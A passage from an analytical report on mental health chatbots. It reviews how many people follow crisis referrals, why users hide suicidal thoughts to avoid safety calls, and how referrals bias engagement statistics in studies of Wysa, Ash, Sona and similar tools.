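Sixty per cent is still far more than the 11.7% in Balance. Part of the gap presumably comes from what each programme counted, since enrolling is easier than attending and Balance recorded appointments poorly. Sibly's users had also chosen to text a coach, so they were probably more open to help than the average employee, and the coach could mention the EAP when it suited the conversation. Wilbourne, who founded Sibly, had no control group and doesn't explain how she arrived at the sample of 77. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would follow a coach's referral, and even weaker evidence of how many would follow a chatbot's.

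### After a crisis line's own referral

Counsellors on crisis lines make referrals too, usually to longer-term care. Hoffberg and colleagues describe three American studies of what callers did next. In Germany, *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 247 users of krisenchat, a service where trained volunteers chat with people under 25. All 247 had received a recommendation to seek further help.

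| People referred | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 392 callers to American crisis lines, 2003–04 | Had made or kept an appointment after about two weeks, by their own account | 33.2% |
| 654 callers to the US national line, 2006–07 | Had followed through after about two weeks, by their own account | 41.9% |
| 247 krisenchat users, 2021–22 | Had contacted the recommended service or person within four weeks, by their own account | 48.6% |
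| The same 247 krisenchat users | Had also had or arranged an appointment or talk | 35.2% |
| Veterans new to the veterans' health system, 2010 | Attended in person within a week, by health records | 71% |
| Veterans who had used that system before, 2010 | Attended in person within a week, by health records | 91% |

Outside the veterans' system, between a third and a half of the people referred reported taking the next step. At krisenchat, about a quarter of those who made contact had neither an appointment nor a talk after four weeks.

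Even these shares may be too high. People who ignored a referral have less reason to answer a survey about it, and the study with the 33.2% figure reached only about half of its original callers. Krisenchat sent its first survey to 5,600 users and the follow-up to only 539 of them, and 280 completed the follow-up. Its recommendations also included parents, who are much easier to reach than a therapist.

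A count of completed referrals can also understate how many people get help. Of 151 suicidal callers to the national line who hadn't followed their referral, a quarter had found a comparable service by themselves.

These rates are probably higher than the rate after a chatbot refers someone to a counsellor, because everyone in these studies had already talked to a trained person about their trouble, and someone who has only typed to a chatbot still has to make that first contact. But texting a crisis line is quick and free, while seeing a therapist may involve a waiting list and a bill. Among callers to the national line, 59.6% of those with health insurance followed through, compared with 35.6% of those without it. The difference was even larger between callers who were already in treatment (76.7%) and those who were not (26.1%).

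This also helps to explain the veterans' results. The veterans had a health system that could see them, and most had used it before. Their figures come from linked records of 13,444 callers, so they don't depend on memory or on who answers a survey, although some visits may have been routine appointments unrelated to the call. The records cover only the callers whom researchers could match to a medical file, about 64% of those eligible. Among veterans who were new to the system, 71% attended within a week, far above the shares in the other American studies. Most people seem to reach care when the service that refers them is closely tied to the one that provides it. A company that buys both its wellbeing chatbot and its EAP could create this tie by having the EAP book a first session while the employee is still in the chat.

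## How the prospect of referral changes what users say

Booking a counselling session while the employee is still in the chat would probably get more people into care, but it would also give anyone who doesn't want a counsellor a reason to keep quiet. Suppose she tells the chatbot on Monday that she has had suicidal thoughts, a counsellor phones her on Tuesday, and the next Monday she ticks "not at all". The data would be identical whether she felt better, perhaps because of the call, or felt the same and wanted to avoid another one.

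Most of the evidence on this comes from ecological momentary assessment (EMA), the repeated phone surveys used in the ResourceBot study. In many EMA studies, a researcher calls anyone whose answers suggest high risk.

### Hiding suicidal thoughts from a survey

Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, asked participants directly whether they had concealed suicidal thoughts during the study. The participants were American adults who had thought about killing themselves in the previous six months. For 30 days an app sent them three surveys a day, with four statements about suicidal thoughts to rate from 1 to 5. A rating of 2 or more on any statement brought up a reminder of crisis resources. If someone rated active suicidal thoughts 3 or more, a researcher phoned within 12 hours to assess their risk and, if necessary, make a safety plan with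 them. If the person didn't respond after three attempts, the researchers took no further action, as they had explained beforehand.

Eighty-one people later recalled having suicidal thoughts while answering a survey. Of these, 59 had considered hiding or understating them, and 48 (59% of the 81) had done so at least once. In that group, 37 gave a falsely low rating, 31 denied having the thoughts, and some did both.

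The 59% is the share of participants who understated at least one answer, so most answers could still be accurate. Participants completed about 80% of their surveys, or roughly 72 each, and 26 people understated their answers more than once. The average rating over the month may therefore be only slightly too low. The high ratings are probably the most affected, and researchers need those most to learn what precedes a crisis.

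The study also had no comparison group whose answers never led to a call. Some people hide suicidal thoughts even from their therapists, so some participants would presumably have hidden them anyway. But people who hid their thoughts in the surveys may also not have admitted doing so, which would make the 59% too low.

### Why people hid them

The reasons participants gave suggest that the calls mattered. Knorr and Ammerman asked for reasons from everyone who had considered concealing or understating their thoughts, whether or not they did so.

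| Reason | Considered concealing (49 people) | Considered understating (46 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want the research team to contact them | 80% | 70% |
| Feared a safety visit by emergency services | 55% | 50% |
| Feared involuntary hospitalisation | 33% | 33% |

A few added that they felt guilty, embarrassed or a burden. The researchers had told everyone that survey answers alone could not lead to a visit from emergency services. None of their 78 completed calls led to such a visit or to a hospital admission. Half of those who considered hiding their thoughts feared a visit anyway, so an operator that explains its rules clearly can expect to remove only some of the fear.

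Of the 55 participants who had a job, 37 (67%) hid or understated their thoughts, compared with 11 of the 26 who didn't (42%). Knorr and Ammerman suggest that employed people may not want to discuss something so private at work. If so, any wellbeing tool that phones people during office hours could have the same problem. This study had no connection with anyone's employer, so people using a tool their company pays for have more to worry about, even if the employee assistance programme behind it is confidential.

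The finding is fragile, though, because the researchers tested 15 characteristics one at a time, so one could easily appear to matter by chance. People who hid their thoughts were also about seven years younger on average than those who didn't, and the sample was too small to separate the effect of having a job from the effect of age.

### Changing an answer after a warning

An earlier study recorded people lowering their answers before submitting them. In *Intervening on High-Risk Responses During Ecological Momentary Assessment of Suicidal Thoughts*, Bentley, Millner and colleagues (2023) followed 198 adults and 236 adolescents after a hospital visit for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. An app asked them up to six times a day for 12 weeks to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they intended to kill themselves that day. Participants knew that a worrying answer could lead to a call, but not which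 answers would. If someone chose 8 or more, the app immediately showed a message saying that the team wanted them to stay safe and might phone soon. The person could then go back and change the rating before submitting it.

Users lowered 22% of these high ratings to below 8. The most common new rating was 7, the highest that would not lead to a call, which suggests that many users were trying to avoid one. Some may have corrected a hasty answer or felt calmer after reading the message, and about one in six of the lowered ratings dropped to 0.

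Knorr and Ammerman describe their own rates as notably higher than this 22%, but the 22% is a share of ratings, not of people. Thirty-one people lowered at least one rating, which is 7% of all participants but about 37% of the 84 who ever chose 8 or more. Even the 37% is not directly comparable with the 59%. Bentley and colleagues could detect understatement only when someone first gave the higher answer, so they would have missed a person who felt an 8 and chose 7 from the start. In the later study, a much milder answer was also enough to prompt a call, so people had more occasions to avoid one.

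Adolescents lowered 43% of their high ratings, and adults lowered 10%. For adolescents, the researchers phoned a parent first. That call is an obvious possible cause of the difference, but the study can't confirm it because the age groups differ in other ways.

Contact didn't seem to drive people away. Bentley and colleagues found that participants answered surveys about as often after their first intervention as before it, allowing for the general decline over time. But a high response rate doesn't show that the answers are honest, because someone who doesn't want a call can keep responding and give answers that suggest less risk.

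### What contact does to later answers

A call may also change how someone feels. Knorr and Ammerman compared each survey with the next and checked whether a completed call had come between them. The ratings of the four statements added up to a score from 4 to 20. After a higher-than-usual score, the next score averaged 4.95 with a call in between and 5.22 without one. After average or lower-than-usual scores, a call made no detectable difference.

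The 0.27-point effect is small on a scale that spans 16 points, and it may not reflect relief. Of the 17 people who completed two or more calls, 11 said they had understated their thoughts at some point in the study, the highest share of any group. Some of the effect could therefore come from people understating their thoughts to avoid another call.

Positive mood, scored from 2 to 10, was lower after calls. When someone's mood had been about average, the next score was 3.90 after a call and 4.38 without one. Concealment doesn't explain this well, because someone pretending to be fine would presumably report a better mood. The calls may have been unpleasant or interrupted something enjoyable. But the researchers called people only after high suicidal ratings, and their model of mood did not adjust for those ratings, so the lower scores may just reflect the bad moments that led to the calls.

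Participants remembered the calls more favourably than the repeated surveys suggested, and about two-thirds said that a call typically reduced their suicidal thinking at least slightly. Both results could be right, since many of the benefits people described lasted an hour or less and the next survey often came later. Asking users afterwards whether a handoff helped is still likely to give a more favourable picture than repeated measurements would.

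Bentley and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of their intervention by examining ratings near the threshold for a call. Someone who rates her intent at 8 is probably only slightly worse off than someone who rates it at 7, but only the 8 leads to a call. If ratings fall unusually far after an 8, the intervention could be the reason. Among the 62 people who submitted at least one high rating, the rating that followed a high one was 0.44 points lower than expected from the pattern for ratings of 5 and above. This difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

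The researchers then ran the same analysis backwards and found that the rating *before* a high one was also lower than expected, by 0.47 points. A call can't change an answer that someone has already given, so at least part of the drop after a high rating must have another cause. The highest ratings were probably brief spikes, with lower ratings before and after. In the 29 people who submitted exactly one high rating, the rating afterwards was further below what was expected (1.42 points) than the rating before (0.75 points), so the calls may also have had an effect. But with so few people, these estimates are very imprecise.

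The questions can affect people too. Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people who had answered phone surveys after a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Nobody monitored their answers or phoned them about suicide risk. In 31 interview passages, people said the surveys hadn't changed their suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In seven they said the surveys had intensified suicidal thoughts, and in four that the surveys had triggered such thoughts or plans. None described a survey leading to a suicidal act. Because these are counts of remarks rather than people, they don't show how common the effect is. But they do mean that even a genuine change in ratings after a call may not be due to the call.

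### Unequal safety calls in two trials

Two trials of the same online self-help programme for suicidal thoughts show that we can't assume both groups in a randomised trial will receive safety calls equally often. If they did, the calls would matter less. *Effectiveness of Online Self-Help for Suicidal Thoughts* (van Spijker, van Straten and Kerkhof, 2014) describes the Dutch original, and *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* (van Spijker, Werner-Seidler and colleagues, 2018) describes an Australian adaptation.

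| | Dutch trial | Australian trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the control group received | An information page, then the programme after six weeks | An online course on healthy living |
| What led to a call | High scores for suicidal thoughts or depression | The top score on any of three questions about suicidal thoughts |
| Safety calls, self-help group | 19 (116 people) | 59 of 207 people |
| Safety calls, control group | 31 (120 people) | 37 of 211 people |
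| Effect on suicidal thoughts | Small advantage for self-help | No overall difference between the groups |

The Dutch figures seem to count calls, so one person may appear more than once. The Australian figures may overstate the number of people called, because they match the number who triggered an alert. According to the trial's methods, the helpline was to phone only people who had left a phone number and had not contacted it within two days.

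In the Dutch trial, the control group received more calls. If the calls helped people or led them to understate their thoughts, the control group's scores fell, which hid some of the programme's benefit. In the Australian trial, the self-help group received more calls, so either effect would have made the programme look better than it was, but it still showed no overall advantage.

A programme that works should also lead to fewer high scores and therefore fewer calls, so the Dutch imbalance may partly be a benefit of the programme. The Australian imbalance may have arisen because the self-help group had more intense suicidal thoughts at the start, or because the programme encourages people to contact a helpline, as van Spijker and colleagues suggest.

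The imbalance is probably too small to explain either result. In the Australian trial, the share of people called differed between the groups by 11 percentage points, so a call would have had to lower a person's later score by about nine points to shift the difference between the group averages by one point. In the Dutch trial, a call would have had to lower the score by more than ten points, on a scale from 0 to 38, to cause the same shift, and the groups' average improvements differed by about two points.

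The monitoring and safety procedures that both groups shared may matter more. Everyone in the Australian trial answered repeated questions about suicide and knew that a high score would trigger an alert. Suicidal thoughts fell substantially in both groups, and the researchers acknowledge that these procedures may have contributed. The improvement could also partly reflect natural recovery and participants understating their suicidal thoughts. Separating these effects would require a group with no safety procedure, and the researchers doubt that an ethics committee would approve such a trial.

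### What experts recommend and what studies do

The case for making the calls is strong despite their effect on the data. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) surveyed a panel that included clinicians, researchers, lawyers and people who had been suicidal. Of those who answered, 94.4% said researchers should contact a participant at high risk directly to assess the danger. For people at low or moderate risk, a majority thought it was enough to send an automated message suggesting a crisis line, a clinician or someone they trust. They also accepted automated messages in anonymous studies, where researchers cannot phone participants.

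Bentley and colleagues cite a 2021 review of studies that followed people's self-harming or suicidal thoughts closely over time. In nearly 40% of the studies, researchers did not monitor answers and intervene, and about half of the studies used automated messages. Two studies could therefore record different levels of suicidal thinking in similar people because researchers in only one of them call participants.

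Knorr and Ammerman argue that overly cautious procedures may make participants less safe, since nobody can help a person who hides her risk. They suggest automated messages as one option, with a call only when there are signs of imminent danger, such as a plan or a very high rating of intent. This approach is compatible with the panel's advice about high risk. It would mainly stop calls to people with milder suicidal thoughts, who have the most reason to find a call unnecessary. But it could miss someone whose condition worsens quickly, and the study was far too small to measure that risk.

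The panel also opposed making people agree to call a hotline as a condition of taking part. Such a condition can keep people out of a study. To preserve anonymity, the Australian trial required everyone to contact a helpline for an identification code before enrolling, and 549 of the 995 people who had consented (55%) never did. Some gave up after waiting on hold, while others said they didn't want to contact the service, in some cases because of bad experiences with helplines.

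### From researchers' calls to chatbot messages

In these studies, the most common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts was to avoid a call from the research team. A referral doesn't lead to a call, so the studies don't show that 59% of suicidal chatbot users hide their thoughts because of helpline messages. The findings apply much better to handoffs and to features that alert a relative.

Knorr and Ammerman provide a little evidence on automated reminders by themselves. They asked participants what would make it easier to report suicidal thoughts, and 43 gave a usable answer. Only one wanted the app to stop showing its reminder about 988, calling it "a deterrent for providing completely true data" because of "strong negative experiences". Seven said that knowing help was available made them more comfortable. By contrast, 23 wanted the researchers to drop or reduce at least one of the more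 intrusive measures, such as calls, emergency visits or hospitalisation. A helpline message therefore seems much less likely than a call to stop people reporting suicidal thoughts, and may encourage some to report them. But participants received both reminders and calls in the same study, so they may have objected less to the reminders because the calls bothered them more.

Chatbot users may also fear consequences that the tool can't bring about. A banner that appears seconds after a disclosure shows that the system detected it, but may leave unclear whether a person has seen it too. Many reluctant users in the Koko trial didn't want the police called, and one participant in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey feared being admitted to hospital. Someone with such fears might soften her next message even if the tool can only show a phone number.

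There is little direct evidence about how the prospect of referral affects what chatbot users say. The benchmarks described earlier can't supply it, because their users are scripted or played by a model. The studies of real conversations measured whether the chatbot responded to risk, and did not compare what people disclosed before and after they saw a hotline message. Two cases hint at an effect, though neither shows that an earlier referral made someone withhold anything. Sophie Rottenberg reportedly told ChatGPT in a prompt not to refer her to professionals, but she kept disclosing suicidal thoughts. Koko's researchers suspected that some users who told the app they weren't in crisis really were.

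Understatement is also harder to spot in a chat than in a survey. In a survey, researchers can look for an unusual number of answers just below the threshold, such as the 7s in the study by Bentley and colleagues. A chat user who has learned that "I want to die" brings up a banner might write "I'm just so tired" the next time. A classifier may then record that her risk has fallen, and nothing in the message shows that she chose the words to avoid the banner.

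The risk is highest for young people. Under Adam's Law, operators in California will be able to respond to an imminent threat of self-harm by alerting a parent or by offering to connect the child to a crisis line. The closest precedent for the parental alert is the adolescents who lowered 43% of their high ratings. They were recent psychiatric inpatients answering a numerical question, so the rate won't apply to chatbot users, but operators should expect some children to become more guarded once they know a parent may be told. Offering the crisis line instead would avoid giving them that reason to hold back.

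Even modest understatement could mislead an employer. Suppose a workplace tool phones everyone who reports suicidal thoughts in a monthly questionnaire, and 100 employees do so. A month later, 30 no longer have such thoughts. Of the other 70, one in five ticks "not at all" to avoid another call. The tool then records 44 recoveries instead of 30. The extra 14 still have suicidal thoughts, but nobody will phone them. The one-in-five figure is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for a chatbot.

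An operator could reduce the problem by asking before it arranges a call. The most common request among Knorr and Ammerman's participants, from 13 of the 43, was for the call to be optional, and three others said they would like to be able to choose a text message instead. If an employee can report suicidal thoughts and still decline the call, she has less reason to lie about them. If she declines, the tool can keep the crisis line's number on the screen and ask her again later.

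## How referral skews data on engagement

When users hide distress, the data on what they say becomes less accurate. Referral can also affect who is left in the data, because some people stop using a chatbot after it refers them. A researcher who then compares distressed users with everyone else is partly measuring how the chatbot responded to the distress.

### When a referral removes someone

*The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that some models have abruptly ended high-risk conversations, including ones about suicidal thoughts, without explaining why. The log then shows a short session, although the user may have wanted to continue.

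The user may also leave the chat, whether or not she contacts anyone. Ajmani and colleagues describe a person in crisis who grew frustrated because the AI "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and who went to sleep without calling one. 16% of their respondents said they went to sleep after talking to the AI, which the researchers consider less desirable than seeking help but still a sign that the danger had eased. In a usage log, these people look the same as those who reached a counsellor.

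Finally, an analyst may delete the user's records. For example, a vendor might drop every account with a crisis flag because it considers those conversations too sensitive to study, or because the referral interrupted normal use.

But many people keep using a chatbot after it detects a risk. The best evidence comes from Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of the mental health chatbot Sona. When participants reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire or, in the second phase, in chat, Sona's clinicians tried to contact them, on average within 12 minutes. They failed to reach 56 of the 81 people with an alert in the first phase and 99 of the 172 in the second. Many of those they couldn't reach went on chatting with Sona:

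| Unreached participants | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted again after the alert | 48 of 56 (86%) | 55 of 99 (56%) |
| Still active at least 7 days later | 27 of 56 (48%) | 41 of 99 (41%) |
| Still active at least 30 days later | 17 of 56 (30%) | 19 of 77 (25%) |

The gap in the first row may be partly due to different definitions. In the second phase, only conversations after the day of the alert counted, while the first phase seems to have also included later conversations on the same day.

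Glasner and colleagues don't report these figures for the people clinicians reached, so the study can't show whether talking to a clinician leads people to stop using the chatbot. They also don't report the figures for participants who never triggered an alert, so it is unclear whether 30% after a month is low. The participants came from online research panels and knew they were in a study, which may have given them more reason to return than someone who downloads an app during a crisis.

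Some safety alerts lead to no human contact. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every case within two hours and decided that none required contacting the participant, so no handoff to a human could have reduced these participants' use of the chatbot.

### Selection bias and informative censoring

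A vendor that studies only the severely distressed employees who are still active after four weeks misses those who left after an early referral. If the employees who left would have used the chatbot more than those who stayed, the vendor's estimate of use will be too low because of selection bias.

Censoring happens when researchers stop observing someone before the event they are measuring occurs. For example, in *Adherence and Engagement With a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Conversational Agent*, Sinha, Cheng and Kadaba (2022) measured how long 49 people with chronic pain used a version of Wysa before stopping for good. The median was 51 days. But 20% were still using the app when the eight-week study ended, so the researchers knew only that these people had used it for at least eight weeks.

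This kind of censoring does little harm, because the end date had nothing to do with how any participant was feeling. Standard methods for censored data assume that people who are no longer observed would have carried on much like those who still are.

A referral can break that assumption. If an analyst stops observing an employee when the chatbot refers her, the method treats her as if she would have behaved like her remaining colleagues, most of whom were not in crisis. This is informative censoring, a loss of follow-up for a reason related to the outcome. Sinha and colleagues avoided it by counting every final use within the eight weeks as disengagement, but this doesn't distinguish a participant who left after finding a therapist from one who gave up.

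Dropout from follow-up questionnaires can have the same effect. In the first phase of the Sona study, 47 of the 81 people who had reported suicidal thoughts answered again after 30 days, and 25 of them (53%) still had such thoughts. The true share among all 81 could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the other 34 still had them, to 73%, if all of them did. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have been avoiding contact. If those people were also more likely to still be suicidal, the 53% is too low.

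### How large the bias is

The bias from leaving out referred users depends on how many there are and how much they differ from everyone else. Let *p* be the share of users whom the tool refers, *K* the average number of sessions among the users the analyst keeps, and *R* the average among the referred users. The average among all users, *A*, is then:

A = (1 − p) × K + p × R

Subtracting this from *K* gives the bias:

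K − A = K − (1 − p) × K − p × R = p × (K − R)

Leaving referred users out of the data changes the average number of sessions by the share of users referred, multiplied by the remaining users' average minus the referred users' average. If the tool refers 5% of users and they average eight fewer sessions than the rest, leaving them out raises the average by 0.4 sessions.

The formula works for any average. Suppose the referred 5% have an average PHQ-9 depression score of 20 and everyone else averages 8. The average for all users is 8.6, and it falls to 8 when the analyst removes the referred users, even though nobody's mood has improved.

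*R* could be the number of sessions that referred users had, which is in the usage log, or the number they would have had without a referral, which nobody can observe.

### An example with 1,000 users

A hypothetical workplace chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 950 average ten sessions each. The other 50 are severely distressed. The chatbot refers them after two sessions, and they don't return. Without the referral they would have averaged 20 sessions, because they had more to talk about.

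| | 950 other users | 50 severely distressed users | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 10 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Referred users excluded | 10 | Not counted | 10 |
| If nobody had been referred | 10 | 20 | 10.5 |

The three overall means are within one session of each other, so a vendor who reported "about ten sessions per user" would be roughly right in every case. According to the formula, excluding the referred users raises the recorded mean by 0.05 × (10 − 2), or 0.4. The result is still 0.5 below what the mean would have been if no one had been referred, since 0.05 × (10 − 20) is −0.5.

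The comparison between distressed users and the others is much less robust. In the recorded data, severely distressed people have eight fewer chatbot sessions than everyone else. Without referrals, they would have had ten more than everyone else. A researcher with only the recorded data could conclude that severe distress makes people lose interest in the chatbot, when in this example it makes them want to use it more. Excluding the referred users doesn't solve the problem, because that leaves no severely distressed users to compare.

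An analyst would see little sign of the skew in the return rate, the share of sessions that the same user follows with another. Every user has exactly one last session, so the rate is 89.6% in the recorded data (8,600 of 9,600 sessions) and 90.5% without referrals (9,500 of 10,500).

The assumption of 20 sessions matters a great deal. Severely distressed people might have left early even without a referral, because depression makes it hard to stick with anything. If they would have averaged five sessions, the recorded data would correctly show that they use the chatbot less than others but would exaggerate the difference.

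More sessions are not necessarily better. If all 50 people found a counsellor after two sessions, the chatbot did its job, whereas 20 sessions might have meant that they kept typing instead of getting help. The recorded mean of 9.6 correctly describes how much people used a chatbot that makes referrals. It is misleading only as evidence of how much distressed people want to use a chatbot.

### When some distressed users stay silent

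Now suppose that 20 of the 50 never tell the chatbot how bad they feel, perhaps because they want to avoid a referral. The chatbot refers only the other 30. The 20 may be a poor comparison group, even though they are also severely distressed and were not referred, because their use may differ from what the other 30 would have done without a referral.

But people who stay silent probably differ from those who disclose. An employee who doesn't trust the chatbot with her worst thoughts may not use it much for anything else. Suppose the silent 20 average eight sessions, and the 30 who disclosed would have averaged 28 without a referral. The average for all 50 is still 20. An analyst who used the silent group as a stand-in would conclude that severely distressed people use the chatbot slightly less than others even when nobody refers them, and that each referral reduced use by six sessions, when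 the true reduction was 26.

The analyst could also overestimate the loss. Some people may hide their distress because they are attached to the chatbot and fear that it will send them elsewhere. If the silent 20 averaged 35 sessions, the referred users would have averaged ten without a referral. The analyst would then estimate a loss of 33 sessions per referral instead of the true loss of eight.

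An analyst can't tell from the usage log which of these is closer to the truth, or who the silent people are. The analyst would count them among the 970 users without a crisis flag, so the supposedly undistressed group would include 20 people in serious trouble.

### The Singapore evaluation of Wysa

The same difficulty arises with real data from the Singapore health care group that gave its staff Wysa. *AI-Led Mental Health Support (Wysa) for Health Care Workers During COVID-19* concludes that the app "appears to strongly engage those with none to moderate symptoms of anxiety".

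Of the 527 staff who signed up, 495 completed at least one session, and these users averaged 10.9 sessions over the two years. After the first conversation, the app asked them to complete the GAD-7 for anxiety and the PHQ-2 for depression, and 158 did. Those with no, mild or moderate anxiety averaged 19.5 sessions. Few people had severe anxiety.

The researchers describe 19.5 as almost twice the average for active users. But that average includes the 337 people who didn't answer the questionnaires, and the formula gives an estimate of how much they used the app. They were 68% of active users, and the two averages differ by 8.6 sessions, so the people who answered must have had about 12.6 more sessions than those who didn't. That leaves roughly seven sessions for the people who didn't answer. (This treats 19.5 as the average for all 158, which should be close because so few had severe anxiety.)

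People who answered the questionnaires were nearly three times as active as people who didn't, probably because keen users are more willing to fill them in. The researchers acknowledge that this sample may be biased. Users with no anxiety were about as active as those with mild or moderate anxiety, so the high activity seems to have more to do with who answered than with how anxious they were.

There are several possible reasons why so few people with severe anxiety appear in the results:

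- Few of the staff had severe anxiety, or those who did were on sick leave.
- They used the app but skipped the questionnaires, or understated their symptoms because their employer was paying for it.
- They tried the app, found that it didn't help, and stopped. The researchers suggest that such people may need care with more human guidance.
- Wysa directed them to a helpline during the first conversation, and they left before the questionnaires appeared.

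Only the last of these involves referral. The researchers don't report how many people Wysa referred, so the study can't show that referral was the cause.

Referral almost certainly can't explain the whole difference between 19.5 and 10.9 sessions. In Wysa's figures, 5.2% of users had a crisis in one year, which would be about 26 of the 495 staff. Losing 26 people would produce a gap of 8.6 sessions only if they each differed from everyone else by about 165 sessions. Referral could more easily explain the small number of people with severe anxiety, since a few departures would change such a small group a lot.

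Severe anxiety is also a poor predictor of who would have received a referral. Neither questionnaire has a question about suicidal thoughts, so a suicidal employee could score low on both, and a very anxious one might say nothing that would prompt Wysa to mention a helpline. The 24 people who were likely to have depression used the app slightly more than those who weren't. This is some evidence that distress in general doesn't reduce use, but the group is small and has the same selection problem.

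### How other studies count escalated users

Other studies of engagement also report little about users who received a referral or a call. The Sona study is the most informative of them because it keeps people with alerts in the data and reports some of their later use.

*Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) examined use of Mental, an app aimed mainly at men. The 5,082 users in the analysis averaged 11.8 sessions, but 30.6% completed only one. The app shows crisis warnings and tells users to seek emergency care when necessary, but the researchers don't report how many people saw these messages. Some users may have left after one session because of a crisis warning, and others because they disliked the app.

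The study also covers only paying subscribers in the United States. It leaves out 10,224 American users who had no paid subscription, so it misses anyone who left after a crisis warning before paying. Analyzing the data by distress would not have solved this, because 42% of the subscribers didn't answer the app's question about it. McAlister and colleagues report that users followed 92.6% of sessions with another one, but this figure mostly reflects the heaviest users, who contribute the most sessions. The share of people who returned after their first session, 69.4%, is more sensitive to early departures.

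In studies of the chatbot Ash, the results often depend on who stayed long enough to be counted. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users who completed questionnaires at the start and in the fourth week. These users averaged 45.9 sessions in four weeks, compared with 28.5 for a random sample of 1,000 users. But the researchers drew that sample only from people who had used Ash in their fourth week.

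A user who left after a referral in the first week would be missing from both groups. The people who completed the questionnaires probably differ from ordinary new users by even more than these 17 sessions. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample underrepresents people who left early, and suggest that people may leave because they feel particularly bad or particularly good. The reported improvements, such as a rise in life satisfaction from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, therefore apply only to people who stayed.

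*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Ash study, reports that the safety system flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for crisis, or about 1%, but not how many people had those sessions. The bias formula requires the share of people, which could be anywhere from one to 76 of the 299 participants, or up to a quarter of the sample. Participation fell from 99% in the first two weeks to 54% in weeks seven to ten, and the main results don't show whether people with flagged sessions were more likely to leave.

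How researchers define users and non-users also affects the results. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) compared chronically ill people who had at least six Ash sessions in six months (active users) with those who had at most one (non-users). Mental health was better than six months earlier for 61.4% of active users and 34.3% of non-users.

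Someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts in her first session, received a referral and left would count as a non-user. The non-users could therefore have included more people in severe distress, which would make Ash look more helpful than it was. Someone who left after two to five sessions would be in neither group, so the comparison would leave out all 50 referred users in the invented example. But low response rates are probably a bigger problem in this study than referral. Of the people the researchers emailed, only 4.5% of active users and 0.7% of non-users completed the survey.

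*Exploring the Role of App Features in Providing Continuity of Care* reports that Wysa users who used features such as the chatbot or journal completed 6.57 coaching sessions on average, compared with 0.55 for those who used none. The app directed suicidal users to helplines, but the paper doesn't report their engagement separately. Users who left soon after being referred would have had little time to try any features, so they would be more likely to be counted among those who used none. Early departures for any reason would therefore widen the gap between the groups, even if the features had no effect.

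The other study covers a free version of Wysa on a Singapore government website. Sinha, Dinesh and colleagues (2024), in *Examining a brief web and longitudinal app-based intervention [Wysa]*, found that people who used the website before downloading the app averaged 13.8 app sessions, while samples of those who went straight to the app averaged about five. They suggest that a brief first experience increases later engagement. But people who found enough help on the website, or in a service it listed, had no reason to download the app. Those who downloaded it had already decided they wanted more of Wysa, so they would probably have used it more in any case.

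### Exclusion at trial entry

Many trials exclude high-risk people before they begin, which affects the results differently from removing them after a referral. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) tested Wysa with people waiting for talking therapy from England's National Health Service in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*. They excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts or a score above 15 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. They assessed 2,161 patients against these and other criteria, invited 625 and randomised 76.

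This kind of exclusion limits whom the results apply to. The trial can't show how Wysa affects people with severe depression, for example. But the researchers applied the rule before assigning anyone to a group, so it doesn't favour one group over the other.

Removing people after a referral can make the comparison between groups unfair. In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each group, ten in each are severely distressed and have an average PHQ-9 score of 20. The others average 8, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. The chatbot detects and refers the ten distressed people in its group, and the analyst removes them from the data. The ten in the control group stay in because nobody detects them.

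The chatbot group now averages 8 and the control group 9.2. The chatbot appears to have lowered depression by 1.2 points, although it had no effect. Meinert and colleagues treated a two-point difference as clinically meaningful when planning their trial, so a bias of this size would matter. If the analyst had instead excluded all 20 distressed people before randomisation, both groups would average 8 and the trial would correctly show no effect.

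Participants can still have crises after a trial excludes people at entry. During the Wysa trial, four people used the app's escalation feature, and the app flagged suicidal language from a fifth person. Meinert and colleagues report that 18 of the 30 people in the final Wysa group used the app, for an average of 24.3 sessions, but don't give separate figures for the five people with escalations. The Ash pilot also excluded people whose suicidal thoughts required immediate referral, and its safety system still flagged 76 sessions.

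Trials that exclude high-risk people are also a poor guide to how many referrals a workplace tool will make. An employer who relied on the Ash pilot might expect a crisis flag in 1% of sessions and hire very few people to respond. In the second phase of the Sona study, which did not exclude suicidal people, 26.5% of participants triggered at least one alert within about a month. The rate was high partly because everyone in that phase had at least mild symptoms and any sign of suicidal thoughts triggered an alert. But an employer who offers a chatbot to all staff can't screen out suicidal employees in advance, so the employer needs to plan for them.

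## How to study engagement without losing referred users

In the example of 1,000 users, the average number of sessions was 9.6, 10 or 10.5, depending on how the analyst treated the 50 people the chatbot referred. Each figure is the right answer to a different question, so an analyst has to decide which question to ask before choosing a method.

### Five questions about the same users

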